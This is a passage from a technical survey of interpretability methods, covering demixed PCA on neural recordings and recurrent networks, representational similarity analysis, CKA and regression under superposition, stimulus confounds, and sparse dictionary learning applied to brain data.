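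To measure the separation, they defined a demixing index, which is the share of a component's variance that comes from its largest part. With four parts, it ranges from 0.25 to 1. The three toy units have indices of 0.49, 0.75 and 0.75, and both principal components of the tilted population score 0.5. For the vibration task, the averages were:

| | Demixing index |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.55 |
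| First 15 principal components | 0.76 |
| First 15 dPCA components | 0.98 |

*Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2014) reported a demixing index of 0.97 for an earlier form of the algorithm. Some advantage over PCA is inevitable, since dPCA uses the labels and its loss penalises mixing. More surprisingly, the dPCA components explained almost as much variance as the same number of principal components. Performance on held-out trials is also better evidence of separation than the index. On 75% of held-out trials in a spatial memory task, fixed dPCA decoders correctly identified whether two squares had appeared in matching positions. Purpose-built classifiers performed about as well.

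The largest components captured condition-independent activity, which did not vary with the stimulus or the decision and made up 65% to 90% of the signal variance in the four data sets. A decoder trained to tell conditions apart does not capture this activity, and researchers had seldom analysed it. Some of it probably reflects a general rise in firing during certain periods of the task. The components also showed that the code for the first vibration rotated during the delay, so the population represented the same frequency along somewhat different directions early and late in the trial.

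In the spatial task, Kobak and colleagues also compared recordings from before and after training. The leading stimulus components were similar, but the decision and memory components appeared only after training.

Which variable appears as an interaction depends on how the trials are labelled. In the two rat tasks, an odour indicated whether water was available on the left or the right. The labels were stimulus and decision, so the interaction components represented reward, which the rat got only when the two matched. Labelling the trials by stimulus and reward would have made decision the interaction. One of these components became active before the reward arrived, and in the harder task its activity followed the pattern expected of the rat's confidence in its choice. An interaction component can therefore represent a simple variable that the experimenter didn't label.

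Most encoders for different variables were close to perpendicular, although dPCA doesn't require it. Of 277 pairs, 38 were significantly non-perpendicular. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the overall pattern is roughly what one would expect if each variable's weights were scattered over the neurons independently. The weights also formed no clusters, so there was no separate group of "decision neurons" or "stimulus neurons".

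Some researchers make the components perpendicular afterwards. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* did this for components that represented an animal's position in a maze and its current set of goals. Doing this to decoders can undo the demixing. In the tilted population, removing the part of *a*'s decoder that lies along *b*'s decoder leaves u, whose output is again *a* + *b*/2.

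Kobak and colleagues needed about 100 neurons for satisfactory demixing. Demixed PCA fails if two variables vary along the same directions, and it requires data from every combination of the variables' values. The researchers had to leave the two pure odours out of one analysis because the rats made almost no mistakes on them, which left the "wrong decision" conditions empty.

### Recurrent networks trained on the same tasks

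The most informative use of demixed PCA on an artificial network is in *A cortical information bottleneck during decision-making* (Kleinman, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Monkeys saw a checkerboard of red and green squares and reached for the target that matched the more common colour. The red target was on the left or the right at random, so the direction of the reach was the exclusive-or of the more common colour and the arrangement of the targets. Once the monkey had worked out the direction, it no longer needed the colour or the arrangement.

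The researchers recorded 2,819 units in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 996 in the dorsal premotor cortex, which is closer to the motor output. They also trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another over time, to do the same task. Each network had three areas connected in a chain. The table shows the percentage of variance in the condition-independent part and along the leading dPCA component for each variable.

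| | Prefrontal cortex | Network area 1 | Premotor cortex | Network area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition-independent | 82 | 46.7 | 86 | 49.4 |
| Direction | 7.1 | 30.9 | 10.6 | 48.5 |
| Colour and target arrangement | 0.9 and 1.5 | 5.6 and 13.3 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.1 |

In both systems, the early area represented all three variables and the late area represented almost only direction. Decoding accuracy for colour also fell, from 93.4% in the network's first area to 51.1% in its third, where chance is 50%. In cortex, the drop was much smaller, from 57% to 51%.

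Kleinman and colleagues chose this network partly because earlier work had shown that its last area carried little colour information, so the resemblance is less striking than it looks. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two small prefrontal variance figures belongs to colour and which to the target arrangement, so it is unclear whether the target arrangement accounts for more variance than colour in cortex, as it does in the network.

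The network was more useful for explaining how colour disappears, because its weights are known. Kleinman and colleagues compared the dPCA axes in area 1 with the connections from area 1 to area 2. The direction axis lined up with the pattern of activity that those connections transmit most strongly, while the colour axis lined up no better than a random axis. Within area 1, recurrent connections amplified colour information. Colour therefore faded relative to direction because the network preferentially passed direction on, not because it suppressed colour.

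This is a hypothesis about cortex that the same recordings can't test, because a test requires measuring both areas at once. It also depends on how the network was built. Removing the biological constraints on the connections made the direction axis line up less well, and making the connections between areas denser let more colour information reach the last area.

dPCA also exposed a difference between networks and people. Wan, Menendez and Postle (2022), in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, trained networks on a task in which each stimulus has to be compared with the one two places earlier. A remembered stimulus is therefore irrelevant to the next comparison but needed for the one after. The networks had 7 or 60 hidden units of the LSTM type, which use gates to control what they remember.

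PCA showed the stimulus code rotating smoothly as a stimulus went from irrelevant to needed, but couldn't separate this change from activity related to the match decision. dPCA separated the two, finding one subspace for stimuli to be compared later and another for stimuli about to be compared. The coding axes reversed within each subspace. Brain-wave recordings from 42 people doing a similar task also showed the code changing with priority, but not in quite the same way, and Wan and colleagues conclude that people and the networks may carry out the change differently.

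### Language models as instruments

The clearest published use of dPCA with a language model is *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (Nour, McNamee and colleagues, 2025), a study of people. In it, 1,100 participants told the story of Cinderella and described daily routines. An OpenAI embedding model turned each sentence-like unit of their accounts into a vector of 1,536 numbers. The researchers then used dPCA to separate changes over the course of both kinds of narrative from differences between the Cinderella stories and the routines.

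The shared time component also distinguished beginnings from endings in a separate set of stories written by GPT models, with 62.9% accuracy, while the component for narrative type reached 53.8%, which was not significantly above chance. People who described themselves as more eccentric communicators produced narratives with less of the time component.

The analysis uses the model as a measuring device. It shows that stories about different subjects share a direction from "beginning" to "end" in the embedding space. Because it uses only the final vectors, it reveals little about how the model computes its embeddings.

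*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) came close to the design that dPCA requires. It had a model play a game with 16 rounds and four possible choices per round, then averaged the model's activity for every combination of round, choice, reasoning level and layer. The rounds provided aligned time points, which free text lacks, and the averages could have been analyzed with dPCA. The paper instead applied ordinary PCA to 64 averages at a time.

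Such designs are rare because they take work to build. Free text doesn't come with labels or with every combination of the variables, and the fifth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the fifth word of another. The number of effects and interactions also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten two-valued variables have 1,024 combinations and 1,023 effects and interactions, but dPCA is practical for perhaps three or four variables.

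### What researchers use instead

The simplest substitute is the difference of means, which is the average activity over texts with a property minus the average over texts without it. If every combination of the variables' values is equally common, this difference is twice the dPCA encoder for a two-valued variable. In free text, they seldom are. If *a* and *b* agree in 90% of texts, for example, the difference of means for *a* in the original toy population is 2u + 1.6v, which is tilted 39 degrees towards *b*.

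A difference of means also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's activity with and without changes to the prompt for each of six aspects of its self-monitoring. The six difference vectors were nearly the same because they were all dominated by a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. Linear probes trained for the six aspects were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.05. The probes removed the shared signal, but their angles are weak evidence for six separate representations. Accidental weights can dominate a probe, as the birth-year experiment showed, and accidental directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

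Srivastav found the direction for language by running PCA and choosing, from 150 components, the one along which two languages differed most relative to their spread. This works if the variable dominates one component, but in the tilted population *a* dominates neither. With the usual noise, the better of the two components separates the values of *a* by 1.9 standard deviations and is as sensitive to *b* as to *a*. The demixed decoder separates the values of *a* by about 5.8 standard deviations.

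PCA and a difference of means can agree on a direction that still mixes variables. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) reports that the first principal component captured most of the mean difference between questions that require reasoning and questions that require recall, so this contrast dominated the activity. But if the reasoning questions also tend to be about different subjects from the recall questions, both methods will pick up the subject as well.

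*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to the average activity of language models playing each of several hundred roles. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among roles, and the role components accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses. Applying PCA to role averages is close to performing only the encoder half of dPCA on one variable. Kobak and colleagues warn that projections of the full activity onto such axes can also reflect other variables. Some of that 19.4% to 33.6% may therefore come from the content of the responses, if content and role vary along overlapping directions.

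Targeted dimensionality reduction, an alternative to demixed PCA from neuroscience, regresses each neuron's activity on the task variables and uses the coefficients as directions. It can handle continuous variables and missing combinations, which would suit language models. However, the review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) points out that the coefficients change over time, so the researcher has to choose a reference moment. On the vibration task, the method's stimulus and decision components explained only 22% of the variance. Newer versions build the reduction into a probabilistic regression model.

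Regression fills in missing combinations by making assumptions about them. If the toy population's fourth condition were missing, an additive model would predict −0.30 for unit 1, although its true activity is 0.10. The completed table would then contain no interaction, whether or not the population has one.

### A fair test on a language model

A fair test needs texts that cover every combination of the variables. For example, product reviews in three languages, with two sentiments and two types of product, would give 12 conditions, as in the vibration task. Each condition would need a few hundred different reviews, so that wording varies within it as noise does in cortex. Reviews in different languages have different numbers of tokens, so the researcher would compare activity at matching points, such as the end of each sentence. Layers could take the place of time, since every layer writes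 to the same residual stream. It is best to leave out the first token because of massive activations.

The demixing index would be uninformative on its own because, as with shattering dimensionality, dPCA without a penalty would score a perfect 1 even on a network with random weights. Twelve conditions in 30 layers give only 360 averages, far fewer than the 4,096 units of a typical layer. The 64 averages in the game study, each with 2,880 numbers, would have had the same problem. The researcher should therefore fit dPCA on some reviews, compute the index on reviews of different products, and run the same analysis on an untrained network and on shuffled labels.

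A comparison between dPCA and its substitutes should use the same balanced texts for every method, because otherwise it would mostly show the benefit of balancing. If the directions for language and sentiment are nearly perpendicular, a difference of means will do almost as well as dPCA. dPCA should have a clear advantage only where the directions overlap.

It would be most useful to compare pushing activity along the encoder with pushing it along the decoder. In the tilted population, adding 2u changes *a* from −1 to +1 and leaves *b* unchanged. A push along the decoder that changes *a* by the same amount also changes *b* by half as much in the opposite direction. If dPCA has found how a language model represents sentiment and language, a push along the sentiment encoder should make the model continue a negative French review with positive text that is still in French.

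## When two populations have similar geometry, do they represent the same features?

The methods so far each describe one population. Comparing two is harder because the units of one have no counterparts in the other. No one knows which voxel of a person's visual cortex should match unit 17 of an image classifier, and even in two networks with the same architecture, unit 17 will have different roles if the networks start from different random weights. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by using the same stimuli for both populations and comparing how similar the responses to different stimuli are within each one. RSA scores are easy to compute, but neither a high score nor a low one establishes whether two populations represent the same features.

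### Comparing tables instead of units

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed the method as a way to relate brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. It has three steps:

1. Show both systems the same stimuli, and record an activity vector for each stimulus.
2. Within each system, measure how different the vectors are for every pair of stimuli, for example by the squared distance between them. This gives a table of dissimilarities with one row and one column per stimulus.
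3. Correlate the entries of one table with the entries of the other, counting each pair of stimuli once.

The two tables are the same size however many units each system has, so the systems only need to share the stimuli. An early study used this to compare fMRI recordings from people with electrode recordings from monkeys. *Object representations match closely between man and monkey*, a summary from the MRC CBU in Cambridge, describes the result for inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area. Each of the 92 images had 91 dissimilarities to the others, and correlating those 91 numbers across species showed which images people and monkeys represented differently.

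The same steps work for artificial networks. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* used 24 objects, which make 276 pairs, to relate fMRI responses, EEG responses and the layers of a convolutional network. fMRI shows where activity occurs and EEG shows when, and a table of the dissimilarities between pairs of objects can connect both to a layer of the network.

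Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative that is common in machine learning. It subtracts each unit's mean and uses inner products in place of dissimilarities. (To get an inner product, one multiplies two activity vectors unit by unit and adds up the results.) The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector:

CKA = Tr(K_a K_b) / √(Tr(K_a²) · Tr(K_b²))

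K_a and K_b are the tables, and Tr(K_a K_b) is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Linear regression compares two populations directly, by predicting each unit of one from a weighted sum of the units in the other. The score is usually R², the share of variance explained on held-out stimuli. Regression is more permissive than RSA or CKA. Stretching one population along some directions changes the distances between stimuli, but the regression weights can undo the stretch. Regression also gives separate scores for predicting the first population from the second and the second from the first.

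*No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) compared regression with RSA in simulations. The simulations generated a response from one set of 20 features, then tested whether each method identified that set over a rival set with some features replaced (five in the reference case). Neither method was better in every setting.

### A perfect score for unequal populations

The toy population shows how much a correlation between tables can miss. Compare it with a flat version that has no *ab* term. In either population, four pairs of conditions differ in one variable and two pairs differ in both. The squared distances between the average activities are:

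| | Toy population | Flat version |
|---|---|---|
| One variable differs | 4.36 | 4 |
| Both variables differ | 8 | 8 |

The two tables correlate perfectly because each contains only two values, with the larger value in the same places. But a linear decoder can read the exclusive-or from the toy population with 84% accuracy, while the exclusive-or is not linearly separable in the flat population.

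The distances do contain the difference. In a flat square, the squared diagonal is twice the squared side, but 8 is less than twice 4.36. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* states more generally that the full distance table captures the information available to any linear decoder. RSA loses some of this information in its last step, because adding a constant to every entry or multiplying every entry by a positive number doesn't change a correlation.

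The correlation can also change abruptly when the geometry hardly does. If the coefficient of *ab* is 0.9, the squared distance for one changed variable is 7.24, and the correlation with the flat table is 1. If the coefficient is 1.1, that distance is 8.84, which is larger than the squared distance of 8 for two changed variables, and the correlation is −1.

Such extreme behaviour requires a tiny set of stimuli. The other two scores don't jump in this way, but the missing feature barely lowers them either. CKA between the toy population and the flat one is 0.998. Regression from the toy population explains all the variance of the flat one, and regression from the flat population explains 95.7% of the variance of the toy one. The remaining 4.3% is the *ab* term. With real data, most researchers would take any of these numbers as near-perfect agreement.

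### The same features in different mixtures

Low scores can mislead too, and superposition is one reason. Take four sparse features, z₁ to z₄, each equal to 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0, and two populations with two units each:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Population P | z₁ − z₂ | z₃ − z₄ |
| Population Q | z₁ − z₃ | z₂ − z₄ |

Each unit works like the one-unit example of superposition described earlier, so a nonlinear decoder recovers about 95% of every feature's variance from either population. P and Q therefore encode the same four features equally well, but with many stimuli, RSA on inner products, CKA and regression all give a score of 0.5.

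Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derived a general formula for this effect. They start from the sparse coding equation y = Az, with n now standing for the number of features and m for the number of units. For stimuli i and j, the inner product of the activity vectors is

y_i · y_j = z_iᵀ G z_j, where G = AᵀA

G, the Gram matrix of A, has a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the inner product of two feature directions. The diagonal entries are the directions' squared lengths, and the other entries measure how much each pair of features interferes.

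The theorem assumes "white" features, which have a mean of zero, a variance of 1 and no correlation with one another. With enough stimuli, the RSA score then approaches

Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) · Tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices. The features have dropped out of the formula because averaging over many stimuli replaces their products with zeros and ones. Liu and colleagues show that linear CKA has the same limit. For P and Q, each Gram matrix has four entries of 1 on the diagonal and four entries of −1 elsewhere. Only the diagonal entries coincide, so the score is 4/8. (The features in that example aren't white, but each unit's mean is zero and the variances are equal, so the result is the same.)

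If each population mixes the features at random and independently of the other, the expected score is easy to approximate. The average of Tr(G_a G_b) is proportional to m²n, and for normally distributed weights the average of Tr(G²) is proportional to mn(m + n + 1). Their ratio is m/(m + n + 1), or about m/n when there are far fewer units than features. For regression, the weights can reproduce only the part of the target that lies within the m dimensions the source population has kept, so R² is about m/n for any m up to n. For 1,000 features, this gives:

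| Units in each population | RSA or CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row has as many units as features, so there is no superposition and a linear decoder could recover every feature. The RSA score is still only 0.5, because random directions aren't perpendicular and the two populations distort distances differently. A low RSA score is therefore poor evidence of superposition, even when the features are identical. Regression is more useful for detecting superposition, though in real data it can also fall short because the features differ.

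### When the features are still recoverable

A low score would be appropriate if packing features together had destroyed them. Compressed sensing, the mathematics behind the recovery rule for sparse codes given earlier, shows when it doesn't. With random mixing and at most k of the n features active at once, the number of units has to be on the order of

m ≈ k ln(n/k)

For 1,000 features with 16 active at a time, the formula gives about 66 units. The mixing must roughly preserve distances between sparse feature vectors (the restricted isometry property), which random mixing does with high probability. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the real threshold may be a few times higher. But even at 200 units, the expected RSA score is only 0.17.

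Liu and colleagues checked the formula with simulations of 1,000 features, with 2 to 64 active at once, and averaged the scores over 200 pairs of random mixtures for each population size. The simulated scores for RSA, CKA and regression closely followed the predictions. Below the recovery threshold, some information is lost, and they regard a reduced score there as correct. Two populations represent the stimuli differently if one can separate two features and the other can't.

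Superposition can also give a pair of populations that shares more features a lower RSA score than a pair that shares fewer. Suppose two populations have four units each, every unit represents a single feature, and the populations share three of their four features. Their RSA score is 0.75. P and Q share all four features but score 0.5.

Liu and colleagues found the same rank inversion in larger simulations, where each population encoded 1,000 features and the two shared 70% to 100% of them. They fixed one population at 3k ln(n/k) units, where n is the number of features and k is the number active at a time, and varied the size of the other. With 50 features active, the fixed population has about 450 units. The expected score is about 0.20 for a pair that shares every feature but has only 150 units in the second population, and about 0.22 for a pair that shares 70% of its features and has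 450 units on each side.

In studies that rank networks by their similarity to a brain area, packing its features more tightly could be enough to make a network rank below one with fewer matching features. Differences in packing could also explain reports that larger models are more similar to one another, since larger models may need to compress their features less. But larger models may also share more features, and similarity scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

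The assumption that two systems mix their features independently is the easiest to dispute. Networks with the same architecture and training data may learn related mixtures, which would raise their scores above the prediction. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample from biology: some cell types, such as face-selective cells, recur across individuals and species, so some features may have dedicated neurons in every brain. The theorem also requires features to be uncorrelated, but real features tend to occur together.

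Liu and colleagues argue that RSA, CKA and regression correctly measure linear similarity between patterns of activity, but that this is a different question from whether the underlying features match. Which question matters depends on the purpose. A downstream area that can only take weighted sums would receive different signals from P and Q, because the best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance and picks up interference from a different feature in each population. A score of 0.5 therefore describes a real difference for that area, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to list what each network has learned.

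### Recovering the features before comparing them

If the mixtures are the problem, we can try to undo them with SAEs and compare the latents. Liu and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 1,024 known features. Similarity scores on the raw activity fell as the number of units shrank, but SAEs trained only on that activity recovered most of the lost similarity wherever the recovery condition held. However, each SAE was given the true number of features and the true number active at a time, which nobody knows for a real network.

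They then compared 630 pairs of layers from two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP, using 50,000 photographs. In most cases, the SAE latents of one layer predicted the activity of the other layer better than the raw activity did. This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because they trained the SAEs jointly for each pair of layers, and the objective rewarded the latents of one layer for reconstructing the activity of the other. The prediction from raw activity was linear, while the prediction from SAE latents included a nonlinear step trained on the target. That step might well improve the prediction even if neither model used superposition.

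In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained SAEs separately on each network, which avoids this objection. They first compared networks using a stricter measure, which pairs individual units across two networks and averages the correlations of the best pairing. Suppose each unit in one network represents a single feature, while a unit in the other mixes three of those features equally. The mixed unit's correlation with any single unit is then at most 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though the first network represents all three features. For an equal mixture of q features, the maximum is 1/√q.

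That example is about matching units, so it doesn't apply to RSA. It also doesn't require superposition, since the toy population has as many units as features. If another population had one unit each for *a*, *b* and *ab*, with the same variances, RSA would give a perfect score because one population is a rotation of the other. But the best one-to-one pairing of units would have an average correlation of only about 0.61.

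To test whether networks arrange the same features differently, Longon and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress 64 sparse features into 8, 16 or 32 units. They trained two networks of each size from different starting weights, then compared how the units in each pair mixed the shared features. Nearly every unit's best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Replacing the units with SAE latents sharply increased the matching score for networks with 16 and 32 units but reduced it for those with 8. The smallest networks shared few features to begin with, which probably explains the drop.

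Longon and colleagues also compared pairs of full-size image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For a vision transformer, SAE latents matched better than units in both layers they tested. For ResNet50, a convolutional network, latents matched better than units in a deep layer but worse in an intermediate one. They suggest that deep layers contain sparser, more complex features and therefore more superposition, whereas in the intermediate layer the SAE's errors outweighed the benefit. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure superposition independently in either layer.

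Regression gave more mixed results. One network's units were usually easier to predict from the other network's SAE latents than from its units. But predicting latents from latents usually worked worse than predicting units from units, and of the small networks only those with 32 units improved. If both SAEs had recovered the same features, regression between them should have been almost perfect. Longon and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the combined errors of two imperfect SAEs. Another possible explanation is that the two SAEs split the activity into different latents, in which case they would be a poor basis for deciding whether two networks share features.

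### Predicting brain responses from sparse latents

Regression doesn't require an SAE trained on brain data, because its weights can combine features into whatever mixtures the voxels contain. Researchers can therefore test the idea on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs that is still too small to train a reliable SAE on voxels.

Longon and colleagues used data from the four participants who had seen 10,000 images three times each. They analysed 7,000 to 9,000 voxels per person in the high-level part of the ventral stream, the pathway involved in recognising objects. They used ridge regression to predict each voxel's response from either the units in a late layer of a classifier or that layer's SAE latents, and divided the scores by the noise ceiling, the best score possible given the noise in the recordings. For the participant they present in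 detail, the latents improved prediction over the units by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three participants showed a similar pattern.

An SAE could improve prediction without separating any real features, because it gives the regression more inputs than the original layer has, and each input is a nonlinear function of the activity. Longon and colleagues therefore included a control SAE with random weights but the same architecture, number of latents, and sparsity. The difference between the trained and random SAEs is a better measure of what the learned latents contribute than the gains of 13.9% and 3.5%, which are increases over the original units.

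Even if the trained SAEs clearly outperformed a random SAE, superposition might not be the reason. Training adapts an SAE to the activity that photographs produce, and another learned nonlinear expansion, without sparsity, might predict voxels just as well. The paper acknowledges that the SAEs may be constructing new representations rather than separating superposed ones. The result does show that a linear model can predict activity in visual cortex better from a classifier's late layers than the raw units suggest. It remains uncertain whether superposition in the classifier is the reason, and the experiment doesn't test for superposition in the brain.

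### Matches produced by the stimuli

The choice of images can also make scores misleadingly high. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) give the example of one system that represents only how shiny objects are and another that represents only their shape. If objects with similar surfaces also happen to have similar shapes, the two tables of dissimilarities will correlate even though the systems share no features. They call this the mimic effect.

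In one experiment, two copies of an image classifier called VGG-16 learned to sort photographs into ten categories. One was trained on ordinary photographs, and the other on the same photographs with a single coloured pixel added, whose position indicated the category. The second network learned to use only the pixel, and its accuracy was close to chance on photographs without it.

Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten pixel positions so that categories far apart in the normal network's activity also had pixels far apart in the image. When both networks saw photographs with the pixel, their RSA score was about as high as that of two normally trained networks. The score was much lower with the pixels in unrelated positions. It was also low when the photographs had no pixel, even for the network with the chosen positions. The same two networks can therefore seem alike or different depending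 on the test images, which Dujmović and colleagues call the modulation effect.

Networks that relied on a small patch of pixels matched recordings from macaque IT cortex as well as normally trained networks did. However, the patches were positioned using the macaques' table of dissimilarities, which no real dataset would match by coincidence. A second test, with human IT cortex, used only the hierarchy of categories to position the patches. Patches for animate things were placed closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and within the animate group, patches for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks trained with this arrangement matched the score of a network trained on natural images, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

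The test with human data makes the problem seem realistic, since many properties of natural images follow the same hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. But in both brain experiments, the networks were given images containing patches or pixels that were absent when the brain responses were recorded. This departs from the rule that both systems receive the same stimuli. A real confound would have to be in the original images, and Dujmović and colleagues say that their results don't establish whether such a confound explains any published match.

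Defenders of RSA can reply that it was never meant to identify the features behind a geometry. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen argue that it is useful to ignore how information is spread over neurons, because a downstream decoder may depend only on the geometry. Some philosophers hold that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations. On this view, two systems with the same geometry represent the same things by definition.

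Dujmović and colleagues agree that the abstraction is useful for studying decoders and describe their results as "not an indictment of RSA per se". They object to the philosophical reply because the geometry itself changes with the test images, so a match on one set may disappear on another. The reply also leaves open questions that many neuroscientists want answered, such as whether visual cortex identifies an object by its shape or its surface. They recommend building a table from each explicit hypothesis, such as one based only on the brightness of the images, and seeing which table best predicts the recordings.

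Regression has the same problem, because a linear map can rely on any property that correlates with the intended one. Held-out images don't help if they have the same confound. A better test uses images that separate the candidate features, such as shiny and matt objects of the same shape, but the researcher has to suspect the confound first.

### Simple features that dominate the score

Even when two networks share a feature, it may have little influence on their similarity score. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property mattered to exactly one output. Yet the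 easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

Keeping only the first two principal components of that layer left the easy property perfectly decodable but reduced decoding of the hard property to chance. Yet the hard property was at least as important to the network. Pushing the activity along either property's direction reversed the network's answer for that property without affecting its answer for the other, and the hard property needed a smaller push.

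This bias affects RSA. When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of properties, some networks looked more similar to ones that computed entirely different properties than to ones that computed the same properties. The comparison used Euclidean distances, but cosine distances gave much the same result.

Liu and colleagues' formula helps explain why. If the feature directions are perpendicular, each shared feature contributes the product of its variances in the two networks. Suppose network 1 represents an easy feature with variance 9 and a hard one with variance 1. Network 2 represents the same hard feature with variance 1 and a different easy feature with variance 9. The two networks share half their features, but their score is 1/82, or about 0.01. A third network that represents only network 1's easy feature has a score of 0.99 with network 1.

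Rescaling every direction to have the same variance would give useless directions as much weight as useful ones, much as least squares did in the birth-year probes. A fixed correction for difficulty wouldn't work either, because the bias isn't always towards simple features. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, ordinary convolutional networks favoured colour, the easiest property to learn, while ResNets favoured shape, the hardest. With other tasks, the ResNets' preference reversed.

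Some of the low similarity between networks that compute the same hard property may also reflect real differences in how they represent it. *Representation biases* (2025) points out that all the natural ways to represent a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, but a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent in this way. For example, a network can compute the exclusive-or of two inputs by detecting "either" and ruling out "both", or by detecting each input without the other. Both methods produce the same answer but use different intermediate features, so a comparison of hidden layers should detect the difference.

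Learning order also affects the gap in variance, which narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard property first. The gap disappeared when they also counted all the variance related to the four inputs that determine the hard property, not just the variance related to the final answer. The hard property had therefore seemed weakly represented largely because the narrower measure left out variance from the intermediate steps.

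Fitting a decoder for a particular feature in each of two networks is a more direct test of whether both represent it than any overall similarity score, because decoding doesn't depend on the feature's share of the variance. But the researcher has to name the feature in advance, and many people like RSA because it doesn't require that.

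## What does sparse dictionary learning find when it is trained on neural recordings?

Longon and colleagues trained SAEs on image classifiers and used the latents to predict brain activity, but other researchers have fitted sparse dictionaries to neural recordings directly. Some of the components they found correspond to faces, movement planning or reward surprise, and these are often easier to interpret than single neurons or principal components. Most of these methods use fewer components than there are units, whereas an SAE for a language model usually has many more components than units.

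All the methods describe activity as a sum of a few learned patterns, but they assume different kinds of sparsity. A component is sparse over stimuli if few images contain it, over units if few neurons or voxels take part in it, and over time if it is active only briefly. A recording can satisfy one of these assumptions and not the others. For example, a signal for planning a movement may last half a second and still involve nearly every neuron in motor cortex.

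### Clusters of images in visual cortex

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in visual cortex that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They used K-means, a clustering algorithm, rather than an SAE. K-means sorts the activity vectors for all the images into a chosen number of clusters, and the centre of each cluster serves as a direction. This amounts to a very strict form of sparse coding, in which each image may use only one dictionary entry.

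They scored each direction by averaging the similarity between all pairs of the five images with the highest activity along it. They usually measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares an artificial network's responses to two images. They also automated a test that people had taken in earlier work. Given nine images that strongly activate a direction, the program picks which of two new images also strongly activates it. LPIPS matched people's choices fairly well for the early layers of a ResNet50, with a score of up to 0.71 where chance is 0.5, but less well for later layers. The poorer match for later layers is a weakness here because much of the brain data came from high-level visual areas.

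| Recording | Images |
|---|---|
| 449 sites in macaque IT cortex, from a study of face cells | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
| 159 neurons in a macaque face area | 2,100 faces of people and monkeys |
| fMRI from eight people, in more than 16 visual areas | 9,000 to 10,000 photographs per person |

The clusters did better than single units on the automated test in all three data sets. The first data set had clusters for faces, keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. In the fMRI data, colour accounted for more of the improvement in early visual areas, and object category accounted for more of it in later ones. Klindt and colleagues also added the activity of just two units. Most pairs were harder to interpret than the better unit alone, but a good fraction were easier.

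The 159 neurons came from a study by Higgins and colleagues, who concluded that single neurons in this area represent separate, interpretable properties of faces. They had compared the neurons with 400 artificial networks that learn to describe a face by a few independent factors. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison, the clusters tended to match those factors better than the neurons did. This is useful support because it doesn't depend on LPIPS.

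The directions also transferred better than single voxels, both between people and between two scanning sessions of the same person. To transfer a cluster to another person, one averages that person's responses to the images in the cluster. Some of the advantage may come from averaging over voxels. If a voxel's signal has a variance of 1 and its noise a variance of 4, its responses in two sessions have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The average of 25 voxels with the same signal and independent noise has a correlation of 1/(1 + 4/25), or about 0.86, although it represents nothing that the single voxels don't. A comparison with averages of neighbouring voxels would help to show how much of the advantage comes from averaging.

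Noise can't be the full explanation, because clusters were also easier to interpret than single units in an artificial network without noise, a ResNet50 trained on small photographs. Klindt and colleagues compared K-means with several other methods on a 256-unit layer of this network. SAE directions were easier to interpret than single units, and K-means clusters were easier still, with a mean score of −0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best SAE (higher is better, and the scale is arbitrary). Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no difference.

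However, they found a gap between clusters and single units in untrained networks too. This makes sense because even a random convolutional network tends to respond similarly to similar images, so a K-means cluster of its responses will tend to contain similar images, which the score rewards. A single unit's axis has no such advantage. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a related problem with the scores researchers use for transformers.

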